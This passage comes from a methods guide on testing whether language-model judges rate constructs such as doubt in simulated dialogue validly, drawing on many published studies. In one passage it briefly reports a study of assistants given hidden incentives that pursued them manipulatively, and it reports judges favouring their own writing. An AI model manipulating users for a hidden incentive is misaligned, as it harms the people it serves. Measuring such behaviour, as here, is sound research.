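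Worked examples in the prompt can have the same effect. In a further experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave the models reassigned definitions and similar texts that people had already labelled. When the examples kept their original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new definitions was only 0.021 to 0.025. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, F1 rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. So a researcher who revises the definition of doubt should also check every example in the construct prompt, because an old example may outweigh the new wording.

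### How much do these tests say about current judges?

Most of these models are small and, by late 2026, old. The largest that Mishra and colleagues tested was Llama-3.3-70B, on 200 texts per dataset with one rearrangement. It followed the new definition for 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the Pakistan reports and none of the manifesto sentences, and kept the original label for 57%, 45% and 49.5%, respectively. Scale alone did not solve the problem, but results from a 2024 model are poor evidence about today's strongest judges.

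Deliberately misleading labels are also an odd test. Someone told that RALLY means a march might suspect a typing error, and none of these studies checked how well people cope with the same prompts. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 declined to answer when given plainly wrong definitions of entailment and contradiction. That would count as failing to follow the prompt, but it may be what a researcher would want.

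In the swapped-names test by He and colleagues, F1 was between 0.064 and 0.191, but the instructions and some definitions still contained the old names. They acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of contradictory instructions. A control by Mishra and colleagues suggests that names matter at least sometimes. After they swapped the definitions of two protest categories, replacing the familiar label names with neutral ones raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.221 to 0.480, but only from 0.370 to 0.400 on the Pakistan dataset.

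Models did respond to the wording of the instruction when the changes were more realistic. Casanova and colleagues gave their models plausible definitions borrowed from other datasets, such as a definition of hate speech for a task about toxicity in general. Narrow definitions that required an attack on a group produced 7 to 12 points too few positive labels, and the broadest definition produced 13 points too many. However, the models' stated confidence stayed about as high as with the correct definition, so a researcher could not have used it to detect the wrong definition.

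The same study found limits to what a prompt can change. When a model mislabelled a text after seeing only the name of the task, adding definitions or examples corrected the error 34.8% of the time, and only 20.8% of the time if the model had been more than 90% confident. These figures may understate how well the models followed the definitions, because "correct" meant matching the dataset's labels, and annotators don't always follow their codebook. One borrowed definition even gave slightly higher accuracy than the official ones (82.6% against 82.0%).

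A better test for Dana's judge would keep sensible label names and make a small, plausible change to the definition. For example, the researcher could state that past failures no longer count as doubt. "I walked every night last spring and slept no better" should then change from EXPRESSES to SILENT, while "I doubt a walk will help" should stay EXPRESSES. People would label the same utterances under both definitions, and the researcher would look mainly at the judge's labels for utterances whose correct label changed. A judge that used its own definition of doubt would give those utterances the same label both times.

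### Tests that change the utterance

The other approach keeps the definition fixed and edits the text. Chen and colleagues score a judge separately on the two kinds of edit described earlier. Its invariance, S, is how often its verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the construct, and its sensitivity, R, is how often its verdict changes after an edit that changes the construct. If J(x) is the verdict on a text x and T(x) is the edited text:

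S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)] for edits that preserve the construct

R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)] for edits that change it

Both numbers are needed to evaluate a judge. A judge that always answers yes has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination in between is possible, so evidence that a judge ignores formatting or politeness doesn't show how much real change it misses.

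Here is a version for ratings of Dana's doubt. The last three columns show what three bad judges would answer.

| Reply | Correct | Always says yes | Rates gloomy tone | Looks for "no better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original:** "I walked every night last spring and slept no better." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Preserving:** "Last spring I walked every night. My sleep didn't improve." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
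| **Preserving:** "That's kind of you, thanks! I walked every night last spring and slept no better." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Changing:** "I walked every night last spring and slept far better." | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Changing:** "I stayed in every night last spring and slept no better." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Slept far better" removes the doubt, the gloom and the telltale phrase, so two of the bad judges get it right. "I stayed in" is more informative because it keeps both cues and removes only the connection to the plan. When a researcher suspects a particular shortcut, the most useful edits change the correct rating but keep the cue that the shortcut relies on.

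S and R don't replace a comparison with human labels. A judge that always gave the opposite of the correct answer would score 1.0 on both, since its verdicts would change exactly when they should. With Dana's four labels, the researcher can also check whether a changed verdict is correct, which means ACCEPTS for "slept far better" and SILENT for "I stayed in".

### Who decides what an edit changed?

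If a language model decides whether an edit changes the construct being judged, the test may only show whether that model and the judge share the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues therefore had people decide. Their construct was overclaiming, which means stating more than the evidence supports. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthened the claim, for example by removing "may".

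One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them mechanically, and a third supplied the judges. Three annotators read each of 478 pairs of sentences in random order, without knowing which sentence had been edited. They decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words responsible. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

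Of the 288 edits meant to change the construct, 246 were kept, compared with only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it. Both types of edit that made sentences longer failed the agreement rule. One annotator thought that describing something in more detail changed what the sentence claimed about it, and the other two usually disagreed. Dialogue would have the same problem, because it is difficult to lengthen a client's reply without changing its meaning.

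### Steady judges that miss changes

The scores reported earlier, S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, are averages over seven judges. S is high partly because Chen and colleagues applied their own cut-off to each judge's graded scores, chosen so that S was at least 0.90. A looser cut-off would have raised R and lowered S. With the cut-off they chose, the judges were steady but missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed.

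Comparing R with the rate of unwanted changes, 1 − S, helps show whether a judge is responding to the construct, since one that changed its verdicts at random would do so equally often after both kinds of edit. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 31.9% of the edits that mattered and 5.5% of those that didn't, so they were responding to the construct, though weakly. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with R = 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, with R = 0.093. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the average may understate what the strongest judges can do.

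The judges detected wider claims more often than stronger ones (0.383 against 0.262) and were least sensitive to removed hedges (0.210). If this carries over to dialogue, judges may rate doubt poorly, because speakers often convey it by hedging. The hedge is the main difference between "I suppose it might help", which leaves room for doubt, and "It will help", which doesn't. But judging overclaiming differs from judging doubt because it requires comparing a claim with its evidence, so a judge of doubt needs its own test.

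The value of S covers only changes of formatting, register and word order, because the edits that changed length had dropped out. This part of the study therefore can't rule out that the judges relied on length, one of the shortcuts researchers suspect most. Across all graded sentences in the study, however, the correlation between length and grade was only 0.025 to 0.114, depending on the judge.

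### Human labels that surface features can predict

If a shortcut predicts the labels that researchers use to test judges, those labels can't distinguish a good judge from one that takes the shortcut. Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in five public datasets by training simple classifiers on length, on counts of features such as punctuation and digits, and on short character sequences. The classifiers never saw a definition of what they were judging.

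According to the abstract, these classifiers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five datasets, but that range comes from only four of them. In those four, each label marks the better of two responses, so random guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers reproduced 67.4% of the labels for MT-Bench, which uses human votes, 62.4% for RewardBench and its successor, and 54.7% for RM-Bench. The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses, and the classifiers' agreement with those ratings was barely above chance.

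RewardBench tried to stop judges from succeeding by preferring longer responses, but it overcorrected. In the released data, the better response is usually the shorter one, so a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

The datasets can still be useful despite these results. If surface features alone predict 62% of the labels, a judge that agrees with 90% must be using something else too. A surface feature can also be a legitimate sign of quality, and sequences of characters carry some of a text's meaning. The problem was worst in a dataset whose labels came from how its texts had been generated, where the classifiers reached 99.6%.

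A study of doubt could easily include the same check. The researcher would train a simple classifier on the length and punctuation of the labelled replies and report its accuracy next to the judge's. If the classifier reaches 80%, 85% from the judge is unimpressive. A better test set would then include more short replies that express doubt and more long replies that express no doubt.

### Splitting doubt into parts

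Pita's advice to ask for a quotation for each part of a construct is part of a larger proposal meant to make some shortcuts visible. The researcher writes a yes-or-no question for each component the construct's theory requires, and a written rule combines the answers into a final rating. Some questions detect the construct, and others distinguish it from similar constructs.

For Dana, three questions might be enough: whether the reply mentions a problem or failure (q₁), whether that problem counts against the suggested plan (q₂), and whether the judgement is Dana's own (q₃). The simplest rule requires a yes to all three.

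| Reply | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I walked every night last spring and slept no better." | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "I was up at four again." | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| "My sister thinks these plans never work." | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| "I usually eat at seven and then wash up." | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

For a construct that is either present or absent, Pita instead recommends a logistic regression fitted to human ratings. This method gives each question a weight, adds up the weighted answers and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the fitted rule is:

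z = −3 + 5q₁ + 0.5q₂ + 0.5q₃, and probability of doubt = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first reply in the table then has a 95% probability of expressing doubt. But the complaint about waking at four and the sister's opinion each have 92%, because nearly all the weight is on q₁. If most complaints in a sample are about the plan, the rule's ratings could still agree well with people's. The researcher would see the problem in the weights but not in the level of agreement, and would then revise the questions or collect better examples.

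The method also helps to trace errors. If the rating of the sister's opinion is wrong because the judge answered yes to q₃, the judge misread who held the opinion. If the judge answered no and the rating is still wrong, the error is in the rule. A single yes-or-no question about doubt would not distinguish these two errors.

Pita's paper contains no new data and leaves a full demonstration on moral foundations to a later paper. It cites one encouraging result from the speed-dating study, where splitting up the task roughly doubled the variance that the model's predictions explained, but better predictions are not evidence that the model used the right components.

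The weights show how the answers are combined, but not how the model arrived at each one. This leaves a gap in Pita's argument that a well-calibrated rule is evidence that the judge runs on the processes the theory describes. The model could answer q₂ from how gloomy the reply is, just as it might have answered the original question. Splitting the construct into narrower questions makes shortcuts easier to find, because each question is easier to test with edits, but it doesn't remove them. Fitting the weights to human ratings can also build in a shortcut that people share.

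### Why a quotation may not explain the rating

Even when the judge quotes its evidence before it gives the label, something else in the reply may have determined both.

Longer explanations have the same weakness. Halterman and Keith read a model's explanations to identify the kinds of mistakes it made, but caution that these may not reflect how the model reached its label. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which added information about a text influenced the judges, which never mentioned it. A shortcut mentioned in an explanation is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of any mention is weak evidence that the judge didn't use one.

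Editing the utterance is a more direct check. Suppose Dana says, "I'm exhausted. I walked every night last spring and slept no better. Nothing ever goes right." The judge answers EXPRESSES and quotes "slept no better". The researcher changes only those words, to "slept far better". If the judge still answers EXPRESSES, the quoted words weren't necessary for its rating. The researcher can also keep the quoted words and remove the first and last sentences. If the rating then changes, the judge was relying at least partly on those gloomy sentences.

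A judge may use several cues at once, so both edits can change the rating. One reply is also weak evidence of how the judge behaves in general. Even with 50 edits that should change the rating, an R of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.72. The researcher therefore needs many such pairs from different conversations, and people to confirm what each edit changed.

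## Can conversations produced under known instructions test the judge?

Having people confirm what each edit changed takes time, and there seems to be a cheaper way to get utterances with known ratings. The researcher has a model play Dana with the instruction to doubt the plan and again without it, and counts the judge as correct if it finds more doubt in the first set of replies. Suppose it finds doubt in 42% of the replies with the instruction and 2% of those without. Very different situations could produce these figures:

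| Case | Replies that express doubt, with and without the instruction | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% and 2% | Makes no errors |
| B | 84% and 4% | Misses half of the doubt |
| C | None in either set | Marks gloomy replies, which make up 42% and 2% |

In case A, the speaker disobeyed its instruction more than half the time. In case B, the speaker mostly obeyed, but the judge missed half the doubt. In case C, the instruction made the client gloomy but not doubtful. The judge's ratings are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which one is true.

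High ratings can also come from wording the client copies from the instruction. If the client keeps answering "I doubt that the plan will work", a keyword search for "doubt" would pass the test too. The result wouldn't show whether the judge can detect doubt expressed without that word, such as in a remark about last spring's walks.

Treating the instruction as the correct label for every reply is worse. The judge in case A makes no errors, but this test would mark it wrong on 58% of the instructed replies. A perfect judge would also have failed the test on the career agent that Nepal and colleagues audited, because the instruction to challenge had almost no effect.

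### Two benchmarks built from instructions

For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) took their labels from the speaker's instructions. They simulated 318 customer-service conversations and replaced some of the agent's guidelines with altered versions. A reply written under an altered guideline counted as a violation of the original one. Judges from several model families checked that each reply followed the guideline the agent had received, which makes it less likely that the agent disobeyed its instructions in the labelled replies.

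But an agent can follow the altered guideline without breaking the original. For example, an agent told to offer only two options also obeys a rule to offer at most three. Yang and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the alterations to avoid such overlaps. They then kept an alteration only if one judge confirmed that the agent's behaviour had changed and another judge, given the original guideline, found no violation. This selects for subtle violations, but also for replies that aren't violations. When the researchers reviewed 464 of GPT-5's errors by hand, they sorted them into eight types of mistake by the judge and had no category for cases where the label was wrong.

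Training on such labels raises the same doubt. A small model, Qwen3-8B, detected 26% to 32% of the violations before training and 87% to 89% after training on 1,400 examples from airline conversations. The improvement extended to healthcare and insurance conversations, but the same procedure had produced the violations in all three fields, so the model may have learned partly to recognize features specific to that procedure.

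*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev et al., 2026) added a human check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both a maths student and a tutor, and the tutor was told to follow certain teaching rules in half of the turns and break them in the other half. Three experts reviewed 1,292 items from 100 of the 500 dialogues and found only 0.85% faulty. As the judge, Claude gave the intended rating 84.4% of the time. If the experts were right, the speaker's failure to follow instructions can't explain most of the judge's errors. However, the experts checked whether turns matched their prompts, which is easier than recognising a rule without being told which one to expect.

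Using Claude in every role is a further weakness. To test for favouritism, Mussabayev and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash re-rate the two best tutors, which ran on Claude and Gemini. The Claude tutor still scored higher, at 84.3% to 79.0%, and they report that this preserved the original gap of five points. But in their main results, with Claude as the judge, the gap is nine points (82% against 73%), so the size of Claude's lead may depend on the judge.

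### Separating the speaker's failures from the judge's

The most direct remedy is to ask people who don't know the instruction what they notice. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 193 people talked with a charity's chatbot that had one of eight personalities. They identified its attitude correctly 88.6% of the time, even though "I am not sure" counted as wrong. This is good evidence that the chatbot expressed the attitude over a whole conversation, but not that any particular message did.

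A judge can also separate two conditions well and still be unreliable about individual conversations. In the study of hidden incentives by Shen and colleagues, ratings of how far the assistant pursued its incentive averaged 4.54 out of 5 in the four manipulative conditions and 1.42 in the two controls. Yet the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings was only 0.57.

The program should hide the speaker's instruction from the judge too, and mix replies from all conditions. Clues in the text can still reveal the condition. If the instructed clients always write longer replies, for example, a judge that relies on length can tell the groups apart.

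To test whether the judge is reacting to words the speaker copied from the instruction, the researcher can word the instruction in different ways. One client might be told to doubt the plan, another that such ideas have never helped before, and a third to expect little from the counsellor's advice. If the judge finds far more doubt under the first wording but human raters don't, the judge is probably responding to the repeated words. If human raters also find more doubt, the wording has changed the speaker's behaviour.

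### Why the speaker and judge should be different models

If one model both plays Dana and judges the conversation, it may misunderstand doubt in the same way in both roles. Suppose it treats any short answer as a sign of doubt. It will write short answers as Dana to show doubt, and then accept them as doubtful when it judges. The ratings will match the instruction even though a human reader would not find the answers doubtful.

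Judges may also favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it, and knowing which model had written the answer did not explain the effect. The models were ranking answers by quality, so the result doesn't show that a judge would find more doubt in its own clients, but it is a reason to check whether it does.

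Choosing a model from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when they share a developer or a base architecture, but also when both models are more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

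n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even across companies. A panel of judges can therefore agree on a mistake, which makes it a poor replacement for human recognition.

Several models are more useful when crossed, with every judge rating every speaker. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats the judge's model family as an experimental factor and never has a judge score its own output. For Dana, two speakers and two judges from the same two families would give four combinations. If each judge finds relatively more doubt in clients from its own family, the researcher should not rely on either judge alone.

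### A study of politeness in a game of deception

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) used several of these safeguards. The study examined language-model agents playing Werewolf, a game in which most players try to find the hidden "werewolves" among them. To test whether polite wording changes how other agents vote, the researchers first had to change a message's politeness without changing its content.

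They took 13 messages and had DeepSeek Flash rewrite each using four strategies. The strategies were to be direct ("bald on-record"), appeal to solidarity ("positive politeness"), soften the imposition ("negative politeness") or only hint at the point ("off-record"). Three direct rewrites failed an automatic meaning check, which left 49 rewrites. Two of the researchers then classified these without knowing which strategy the model had been given.

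| Requested strategy | Rewrites | Both recognised the strategy | Both found the meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Positive politeness | 13 | 92% | 85% |
| Negative politeness | 13 | 77% | 92% |
| Off-record | 13 | 69% | 8% |
| All | 49 | 84% | 63% |

The rewriter mostly followed its instructions, but it often changed more than politeness. In one off-record rewrite, an accusation that a player looked like a wolf protecting a partner became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." If other agents had reacted differently to this message, the cause could have been the lost accusation rather than the change in politeness. Li and colleagues therefore left the off-record strategy out of their main experiment.

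The 8% figure is uncertain because the two researchers' kappa was only 0.14 for whether the meaning had survived, compared with 0.77 for strategy. Across all 52 items, including the three originals shown in place of failed rewrites, one researcher accepted 46 and the other 37, and they agreed on only three losses of meaning. A hint by definition leaves part of the message to the listener, so they may have disagreed about how much it can leave out. Still, the automatic check had passed all 13 off-record rewrites, so using a model from a different company than the rewriter's was not enough to make the check reliable here.

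That same model, GPT Luna 5.6, also judged politeness. Its input included the message, the speaker and the phase of the game, but never the requested strategy. On the 43 items where the two researchers agreed, which are the easier ones, it matched them 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. On all 52, its kappas with the individual researchers were 0.74 and 0.77, about the same as the kappa between the two researchers.

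The judge's ratings matched the requested strategy on 45 of 52 items. The shortcut would have produced only this figure, without showing whether the judge or the rewriter caused the seven mismatches. Five of the seven were off-record requests. Both researchers had recognised the hint in three of these, so the judge probably missed it. They had disagreed about the other two, so the rewriter may have been at fault.

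### Why the judge did worse on outside data

Li and colleagues also tested the judge on 135 items from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025). Accuracy fell to 70% and kappa to 0.59. The judge correctly identified all 31 direct remarks but only one of 14 off-record ones.

The items came from scenarios in which someone comments on another person's performance, such as a presentation. Each scenario specified the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and the speaker's goal, such as being kind. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the politeness labels with access to this information, and Zhao and Hawkins then checked every label by hand. If a speaker privately gives a performance zero hearts, "It was interesting" is clearly a polite understatement. The judge saw only the remark, which could just as well be sincere. Li and colleagues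 attribute the gap to this difference in information.

Their explanation is convincing for the off-record remarks, but these account for only 13 of the judge's 40 errors. In another 21, the judge labelled positive or negative politeness as direct, which a hidden opinion doesn't obviously explain. Part of the reason may be that Zhao and Hawkins labelled individual words and phrases, with up to three strategies each, while the judge gave the whole remark one label and was told not to rely on polite phrases alone. A remark with one friendly phrase could therefore count as positive politeness under their scheme and direct under the judge's.

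The same problem can arise when people label Dana's replies. Someone who has read her instruction is more likely to hear doubt in "Sure, write it down", and a judge given only the conversation will then seem to miss it. If the rating is meant to describe what the reply expresses, the human raters should not see the instruction either.

The 52 rewrites also contained equal numbers of each strategy, but the judge labelled 88% of 1,429 messages from ordinary games as direct. Li and colleagues did not check those labels by hand. The judge's three runs gave differing labels for 81 of the 178 messages not labelled direct, so the finding that the agents are mostly direct is more reliable than the breakdown of the remaining messages.

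### Ratings that should stay the same

Even if people confirm that a speaker followed an instruction, a rise in the corresponding rating doesn't prove that the judge measured the intended construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a measure needs both convergent evidence, which shows that it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence, which shows that it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different constructs.

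They recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. In one set of data they re-examined, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on who gave them, or on how they were collected, than on the trait being rated. One common cause of this pattern is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects every judgement about them.

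The same logic applies to instructions. Suppose a model plays Dana's counsellor under three instructions, to be warm, to challenge the client's assumptions, or to give specific advice. A judge rates every reply on all three constructs. This invented table shows how many percentage points each yes rate rises or falls compared with a counsellor who has none of these instructions:

| Instruction | Warmth | Challenge | Specific advice |
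|---|---|---|---|
| Be warm | **+40** | −2 | +3 |
| Challenge assumptions | −3 | **+35** | +4 |
| Give specific advice | +2 | +3 | **+45** |

The bold figures are convergent evidence, because each instruction raises the rating it should. The others are discriminant evidence, because they barely move. A judge that was really rating how good the counsellor seemed might produce this table instead:

| Instruction | Warmth | Challenge | Specific advice |
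|---|---|---|---|
| Be warm | **+30** | +24 | +26 |
| Challenge assumptions | +22 | **+25** | +23 |
| Give specific advice | +27 | +26 | **+31** |

The bold figures average 29 and the others 25, so only about four points of the increase are specific to the instructed construct, compared with 39 in the first table. A researcher who tested one construct at a time would miss this, because every instruction still raises its own rating by at least 25 points.

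The second table doesn't prove that the judge is at fault, because the instructions may really have changed all three behaviours. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that this happens often with simulated users. For example, when they changed only a user's appetite for risk, the user's choice of phone-case colour could change too. Even when they told five open models that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, the choice shifted noticeably in 38% to 76% of the test scenarios, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced this to at most 3.6%, but sometimes weakened the effect of the attribute they were studying.

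To find out whether the speaker or the judge is responsible, people can rate a sample of the same replies on all three constructs. If their warmth ratings also rise when the counsellor has to give specific advice, the replies probably did become warmer. But people also show halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared scores for different traits of the same essays. On one set of essays, the typical LLM judge had a halo of 0.19 on the study's scale, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. Having different people rate each construct would therefore help, because no one person's general impression could affect all three sets of ratings.

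### A measure that doesn't ask a judge

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different ones is evidence of validity. Two language models that answer the same construct prompt are quite similar methods, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) provides a more distinct method. It evaluates simulated speakers without using a language model as a judge, and compares them with people who played assigned characters in the PersonaChat collection.

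They measure adherence with a search engine. The character's description is the query, and the engine has to find that character's conversation among up to 1,000 others. It scores 1 if the right conversation comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. For the human conversations, the average fell to about 0.3 in the largest pools. A simulated speaker loses points for being harder to find than people are, but also for being easier, since a client who recites her profile is not realistic. If aᵢ is the human average for pool size i, bᵢ the simulated one and wᵢ a weight, the score is:

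Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ / max(Σ wᵢaᵢ², Σ wᵢbᵢ²)

A simulation whose averages are all 20% lower than the human ones scores 0.80, and one whose averages are all 20% higher scores 0.83.

A second measure, consistency, comes from authorship verification. A program compares sequences of four characters in two text samples and estimates whether the same speaker produced both. The third, naturalness, uses an entailment classifier to look for contradictions and check how well each turn follows from the last.

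Bao and colleagues tested ten collections of simulated conversations. The table shows four of them, where 1 would match the human conversations exactly.

| Source of conversations | Adherence | Consistency | Naturalness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.962 | 0.951 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 | 0.877 | 0.959 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat | 0.811 | 0.955 | 0.904 | 0.890 |

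Qwen3 14B had the best consistency of all ten but the second-worst naturalness, a difference that would not show in a single score. The ten overall averages all lie between 0.888 and 0.951, so their ranking is less informative.

These methods are unlikely to share a judge's bias towards its own writing, but they have other weaknesses. In nine of the ten simulated collections, conversations averaged 25 to 35 messages, compared with about 16 for the human ones, so the search engine usually had more text to work with. Character sequences reflect topics as well as style, so a speaker who keeps mentioning her turtle is easy to recognise however her style varies. The only human conversations used for comparison came from PersonaChat, where strangers make small talk, and counselling clients may normally reveal much more or less about themselves. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings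 of the same simulated conversations.

The scores also describe whole collections of conversations, so they can't confirm a rating of one reply. For Dana, the search engine could be a rough check on the judge's average. The researcher would write profiles for several clients who differ only in how they regard the plan, then test whether the engine can match each profile to its conversation. If it can't, the judge may still be right, because doubt about a plan is harder to search for than a concrete detail like a pet turtle. If it can, the researcher should remove any sentences copied from the profiles and try again, since copied wording would help the search engine as much as the judge.

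## How do rating errors change a study's conclusions?

A judge that passes all these tests will still get some ratings wrong. Its errors can make a behaviour look more or less common than it is, or create an apparent difference between two groups that behave alike. Researchers who have human labels for some of their data can estimate these distortions and sometimes remove them.

### Correcting a rate

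Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *INSTRUCT-FD*, report the counts that a correction needs. They tested six spoken dialogue systems that can listen and speak at the same time. Each system received an instruction about turn-taking, such as to stay silent while the user speaks or to interrupt when the user contradicts an earlier statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged from a time-stamped transcript whether the system had complied. The researchers checked 180 of these judgements by hand:

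| | System complied | System did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 51 | 7 | 58 |
| Judge: no | 13 | 109 | 122 |
| Total | 64 | 116 | 180 |

Sensitivity is 51/64 ≈ 0.797 and specificity is 109/116 ≈ 0.940. Raw agreement is 0.89 and kappa is about 0.75, which most researchers would consider good.

Let θ be the true rate of compliance, p the share that the judge marks yes, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge's yes ratings are a mixture of true cases that it found and false alarms:

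p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Suppose this judge marks 30% of a new set of cases yes. The corrected rate is (0.3000 + 0.9397 − 1)/(0.7969 + 0.9397 − 1) ≈ 32.5%. If it marks 10% yes, the corrected rate is about 5.4%. The correction lowers the second rate because false alarms outnumber misses when a behaviour is rare. Misses increase as the behaviour becomes more common, and for this judge they outnumber false alarms once the true rate exceeds about 23%, so the correction raises the first rate.

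The corrected figures are also less certain than they look, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With 1,000 new cases, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 40% for the first example and from 0% to 11% for the second. The second interval includes zero, so the behaviour may never occur in data where the judge reports it in 10% of cases.

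The judge did not improve precision in either example. If people had instead labelled 180 random cases from the new data, the interval would have been about ±7 points in the first example, the same as with the judge, and about ±3 points in the second, half as wide as with the judge. A formula from Lee and colleagues implies that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly, and even then only for rates near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on one benchmark of human preferences was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. The judge's main advantage is that a researcher can reuse the same 180 labels for each new dataset, provided that the error rates stay the same.

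### Do the error rates carry over?

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation data and the new data, even if the true rate differs. A judge that labels gloom as doubt will have a lower specificity with gloomy clients than with cheerful ones, so error rates measured on one group can't be used to correct the ratings of the other.

Gemini Live's corrected score in *INSTRUCT-FD* depends heavily on which error rates are used. The judge rated 64.4% of its cases as compliant, the highest score of any system. Correcting for the error rates from all 180 checked cases raises this to 79%. But on the 30 checked cases from Gemini itself, the judge recognised 16 of 19 compliant responses and rejected 8 of 11 noncompliant ones, which gives a corrected score of 65%. Eleven cases are far too few to estimate specificity well, so 65% isn't clearly more accurate than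 79%. The judge's errors also varied by instruction, and the checked sample had a different mix of instructions from the full benchmark. Still, the 14-point gap is large enough that the pooled error rates shouldn't be trusted without more labels.

### How unequal errors create an effect

Suppose a researcher compares two groups of simulated clients. Both express doubt in 20% of their utterances, but the instruction for the second group also makes its clients sound gloomier, so the judge makes more false alarms.

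| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of doubt | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| True cases found | 16% | 16% |
| False alarms | 4% | 12% |
| Observed rate | 20% | 28% |

The eight-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. With 500 independent utterances per group, it would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003), and collecting more utterances would only make the false result look more certain. If the error rates had been the same in both groups, the observed difference would have equalled the true difference multiplied by (q₁ + q₀ − 1). Equal errors therefore shrink a real difference but don't create or reverse one, as long as the judge is better than chance.

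Correcting both groups with the same error rates widens the gap between them in this example. If the researcher uses the average specificity of 0.90, the corrected rates are about 14% and 26%, a gap of 11 points. Both rates return to 20% only if the researcher corrects each group with its own error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same thing with real data. Judges marked two models' answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. In biology, the first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. A judge based on Mistral Large scored it as 12.7 points less accurate, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this deficit to 33.0 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction gave a deficit of 21.8 points. The confidence intervals for both corrected estimates excluded the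 true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With the Mistral judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

The reason is that the judges could barely tell the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For the Mistral judge, it was 0.09 on the first model and 0.38 on the second. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between groups. A difference close to zero isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for both groups. On the mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, and the shared correction still produced a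 false gap of 6 to 9 points.

### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

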